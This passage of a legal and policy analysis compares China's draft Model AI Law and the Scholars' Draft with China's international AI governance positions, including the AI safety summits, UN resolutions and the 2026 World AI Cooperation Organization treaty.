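Version 2.0 was the first version the Initiative could have influenced. The best test of that influence is whether version 2.0 or 3.0 added anything that the Initiative had and version 1.0 lacked, such as support for a UN institution or help for developing countries. The published summaries mention neither.

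Two additions in version 2.0, the open-source rules and the ethics committee, overlap with the Initiative's calls for open-source AI and stronger ethical review, but both have likelier explanations, and any influence from the Initiative was probably small. Article 16 of version 1.0 already supported open-source platforms, and Qiheng Chen raised an objection about open-source models in Webster and Zhou's forum in August 2023, before the Initiative existed. Zhou Hui presents the open-source rules as a way to encourage innovation and the committee as help with ethics reviews, and does not mention the Initiative in his account.

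The drafters do want an international audience. Global Times reported that they would translate version 2.0 into English, French and Spanish, partly to support cooperation on AI governance. Zhou and colleagues present version 3.0 as a contribution to global governance and say that national experiments can help shape rules across borders. Other countries could borrow from the draft even if it had no cooperation clause.

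### The Scholars' Draft

The Scholars' Draft by Zhang and colleagues does follow the Initiative. Article 78 adopts the Initiative's formula for security (common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable) and its call for open, fair and effective governance. Zhang Linghan, the first-named drafter, writes in the symposium that the draft puts the Initiative's people-centred approach into practice.

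The Model AI Law has a chapter of four articles on international cooperation. Besides general cooperation, the chapter provides for aid to developing countries, countermeasures, and work with foreign police and courts against terrorists and organised crime. It refers to China's responsibility as a permanent member of the UN Security Council but does not mention a UN institution for AI.

Covering more subjects does not make the promises easier to enforce. The draft usually assigns them to "the PRC", sets no deadlines, and includes no international task in its list of regulators' duties. Article 81, on police and judicial cooperation, is somewhat firmer because it refers to treaties that China has joined, which contain their own obligations. The Scholars' Draft does not require China to share incident reports or test models jointly with other governments either.

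Article 64 promotes mutual recognition of security assessment *results*, which is closer to what the German company wants than recognition of rules and standards. But the article is about building up China's assessment industry and does not mention foreign testing bodies. The company would also be worse off on fines, because the Scholars' Draft does not include certification among the factors for setting them.

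Its countermeasures clause, Article 79, covers discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations, whereas Article 60 of version 1.0 refers to measures against the PRC. A foreign ban on a single Chinese AI company could clearly trigger Article 79, but China could use Article 60 only if it first treated the ban as a measure against the country.

### Defence or further fragmentation

Article 60 can be read as a defence against export controls or as a source of further fragmentation, with each country shutting out the other's AI. No known commentator has argued for either reading, and none of the five contributors to Webster and Zhou's forum discusses the article. The closest evidence is commentary on the wider dispute.

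In the Initiative, the Chinese government objects to unilateral coercion and supply chain disruption, which supports the defensive reading. Cheng Ying also describes continuing American pressure as a medium- to long-term challenge for China's AI industry, though she proposes funding, tax relief and better policies on skilled workers, not retaliation. The wording of Article 60 also fits this reading, because another country has to act first.

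Arguments by Chinese scholars also support the worry about fragmentation. Xu and Zhang directed their warning about conflicts between legal systems at the EU, but it applies to retaliation too. Shen and a co-author hold that international law is needed to reconcile the differences between the laws of the EU, the United States and China. Retaliation would add a second restriction without removing the first, and companies on both sides would face both.

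Article 60 is defensive in that it lets China act only in response to foreign measures, but using it would still risk fragmentation. World Trade Organization rules also allow retaliation, but a member normally needs authorisation first and must keep its response equivalent to the harm it has suffered. Article 60 has neither safeguard. Adding a duty to consult, a cap based on the harm and an end date tied to the foreign measure would let China defend itself with less risk of lasting fragmentation.

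## Comparing the law with China's positions in international forums

China has been active in international AI governance without having a domestic AI law. Since October 2023 it has signed summit declarations, sponsored a UN resolution and, in July 2026, signed a treaty to create an AI organisation in Shanghai. The declarations and the resolution are not binding, but the treaty will bind its members once in force. This makes it a firmer commitment than Article 11, the cooperation clause of the Model AI Law.

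### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks after China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, whether intended or not.

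At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Chinese officials attended the ministers' session but did not sign its statement, which 27 countries and the EU supported. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed separate voluntary safety commitments for companies. The missing government signature probably did not reflect a lasting change of policy, because China signed again at the Paris summit in February 2025, when the United States and Britain declined. Both China and the United States endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

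China has been more selective about military AI. At a separate summit on military uses in September 2024, it did not endorse the blueprint that about 60 countries supported. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Resolutions and new bodies at the UN

China co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which the United States drafted and the Assembly adopted in March 2024. China's own resolution followed on 1 July 2024, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. It covers only civilian AI and concerns capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. The resolution encourages states to train people, give technical assistance and transfer technology on agreed terms. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business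 environment, a phrase China can cite against export controls.

The UN General Assembly set up two permanent bodies in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325 (2025), which it adopted without a vote. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research each year but cannot make rules. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all member states and first held in July 2026. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, notes that these UN processes cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty (Magliveras, 2026).

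### The Action Plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Its 13 points turn the principles of the 2023 Initiative into proposals on matters such as data, energy use, open-source software and standards. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for AI governance and supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which the Assembly had created yet. It relies on existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards.

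The point on safety contains proposals for risk testing, stricter management of riskier systems, and sharing information about threats. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law has domestic counterparts to the first two but not the third.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day. He warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), a notice from a Fudan University research centre, reports that China was still inviting members in June 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

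Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization on the first day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among them. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries. The United States did not join.

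Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to a later notice from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan. Together with the original 29, that makes 37, but the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November. Another state most likely signed after July, since Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) appears to include China in the original 29. Any state may apply, and the members decide on applications through the organisation's Council.

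**Functions.** WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Magliveras's article-by-article account of the agreement lists six functions:

- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
- cooperating on capacity-building
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- joint work on science, technology and open-source software
- promoting global governance and convergence with the UN process
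- working with other international organisations

None of these is a power to inspect companies, license models or impose fines. The functions Magliveras lists are about coordination, and they give little support to his speculation that WAICO could one day issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. The official Chinese description is also modest. Xinhua reported on 19 July that WAICO is a platform for exchange, that members remain free to cooperate with others, and that joining brings no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development.

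The agreement creates a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council decides by consensus or, if consensus proves impossible, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend.

With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of their votes would carry a decision if nobody abstained. With the original 29, the figures would be 20 and 14. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) China has no veto under these rules, so the other members could outvote it.

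Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Council may take members' level of development into account. It can also accept money from companies and individuals if the gift does not distort WAICO's aims. A member can leave with at least one year's notice but still owes any unpaid amounts.

The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature acted first, when its Standing Committee approved the agreement without reservations on 6 November 2026. The Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and that its foreign ministry would notify China.

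China and Russia therefore account for two of the three approvals. A domestic decision does not count toward the total until the state completes the formal steps, which for Russia include notifying China. One more ratification could change whether WAICO legally exists, so anyone who needs to know for a case can ask the Chinese foreign ministry for the current list. On 9 November, the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun described WAICO as still being set up (Yicai, 2026).

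Magliveras considers the low threshold a risk. If WAICO started with three members, two would make a quorum, and he warns that one vote could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, because one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. But his broader worry is sound, because an organisation of two or three states would hardly be the global body its founders describe.

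Suppose that a company in Kenya, a founding member of WAICO, sells software that recognises crop diseases to a farm cooperative in Yunnan. Under version 1.0, the company would have to name an authorized representative in mainland China and, if the product was not on the Negative List, file it. Kenya's membership would not change either duty or oblige the Chinese regulator to accept a Kenyan test certificate, although the two governments could use WAICO to negotiate recognition.

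If the product were on the Negative List, Kenya could object in WAICO's Council that requiring a Chinese subsidiary conflicts with one of WAICO's stated purposes, a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development. The argument would be political, because the phrase states an aim and gives companies no right to market access, and WAICO has no court to enforce it.

### The cooperation plan of July 2026

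The day after the signing, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. This 2026 plan sets out what China itself intends to do with partners, whereas the 2025 Action Plan, which is easily confused with it, addresses all countries.

Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives, which cover high-quality data, affordable computing power, open-source software, AI in industry, training, joint rules and standards, collaboration on AI safety governance, and "AI for Good". The plan also extends "AI plus", China's domestic programme for bringing AI into the rest of the economy, to cooperation abroad. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes the overall aim as narrowing the global "intelligence divide".

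The planning document guides Chinese departments and gives foreign companies no rights. It is still more specific than Article 11, which does not mention data, computing power, training or safety.

A companion plan on AI ethics came out on the same day under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan asks countries to apply ethical rules throughout an AI system's life and to sort risks by category and level, in line with their own conditions. It was drafted within the framework of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

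### China's positions and the articles of the law

Six positions recur in these documents. The table shows which of them version 1.0 would support with legal powers or duties inside China.

| China's position | Articles in version 1.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The UN is the main venue for AI governance | None; Article 11 does not name a forum | Silent |
| All countries have an equal right to develop AI | Article 60 lets China answer discriminatory restrictions on itself | Legal means for China's own claim; silent on other countries' rights |
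| Richer countries should help others build AI capacity | None; Article 11 covers exchange and cooperation in general | Silent on aid |
| Countries should share standards | Article 11 promotes mutual recognition; Article 62 counts compliance with standards when the regulator sets a fine | Mostly repeats the aim |
| States have sovereignty over AI in their territory | Articles 2, 41 and 59 apply Chinese law to foreign firms and allow restrictions on them | Legal means for China's sovereignty; silent on Chinese firms abroad |
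| Humans must control extreme risks | Articles 23 and 24 (permits), 34 (incidents and withdrawal), 39 (evaluation) and 52 (security review) | Domestic legal means, but no international ones |

Version 1.0 reflects the parts of China's international position that protect China more strongly than the parts that promise something to other countries. This is partly normal for a domestic statute, which regulates companies and agencies, because governments usually make promises to each other by treaty. The draft does not mention the UN, but this does not contradict China's diplomacy. However, the draft is not proof that China has written its international promises into law.

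A permit system could stop a model that poses extreme risks from being released, which no summit declaration can do. But the Negative List's criterion on harm concerns attack and misuse, so a model that escaped its operators' control without outside interference would not clearly meet it. The regulator could list such models for their economic importance, but version 1.0 has no criterion specifically for loss of control.

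The matches in the table do not show that either side copied the other. Version 1.0 is older than every summit, resolution and plan described here, so none of them can have shaped it. The model law could have influenced China's later positions, but this is undocumented.

### Help for developing countries or competition with the United States

Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Guo said that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for these countries. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) argues that technology is advancing rapidly while governance is fragmented and developing countries are badly under-represented.

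Good evidence supports the complaint about representation. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Ten countries, nearly all of them rich, and the EU issued the leaders' declaration at Seoul. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the WAICO signing, called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

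Other observers emphasize rivalry more. Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, describes the proposal as a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business outlet, also describes an ambition to lead on standards and infrastructure, and notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system. Magliveras describes WAICO as part of a contest for influence that he compares to the Cold War, and thinks its promoters are mainly interested in Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

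Some Chinese writing also supports this reading. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises commentary contrasting an inclusive path led by China with an American one based on export controls. Xu and Zhang also cited influence over international rules when arguing for a broad extraterritorial scope.

The two explanations are compatible, because China can gain influence by offering developing countries something they lack, and those countries can benefit even if influence is its motive. The voting rules support the official account, since small states could defeat China in the Council. But China has far more AI to sell than most other members, so the matching of buyers and suppliers is evidence for the sceptics' view.

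The argument about representation is also weaker than it was in 2023, because the Global Dialogue now gives every UN member a seat. China's supporters can reply that the Dialogue is only for discussion, while WAICO is meant to deliver training, technology and joint projects. That is a fair reason for a second organisation, but it applies less well to governance rules and standards, where two venues could produce competing texts. The agreement calls for convergence with the UN process, and Xinhua reports that WAICO will support the UN's role. If WAICO adopted a standard that differed from one agreed at the International Telecommunication Union, that would suggest its members give this commitment little weight.
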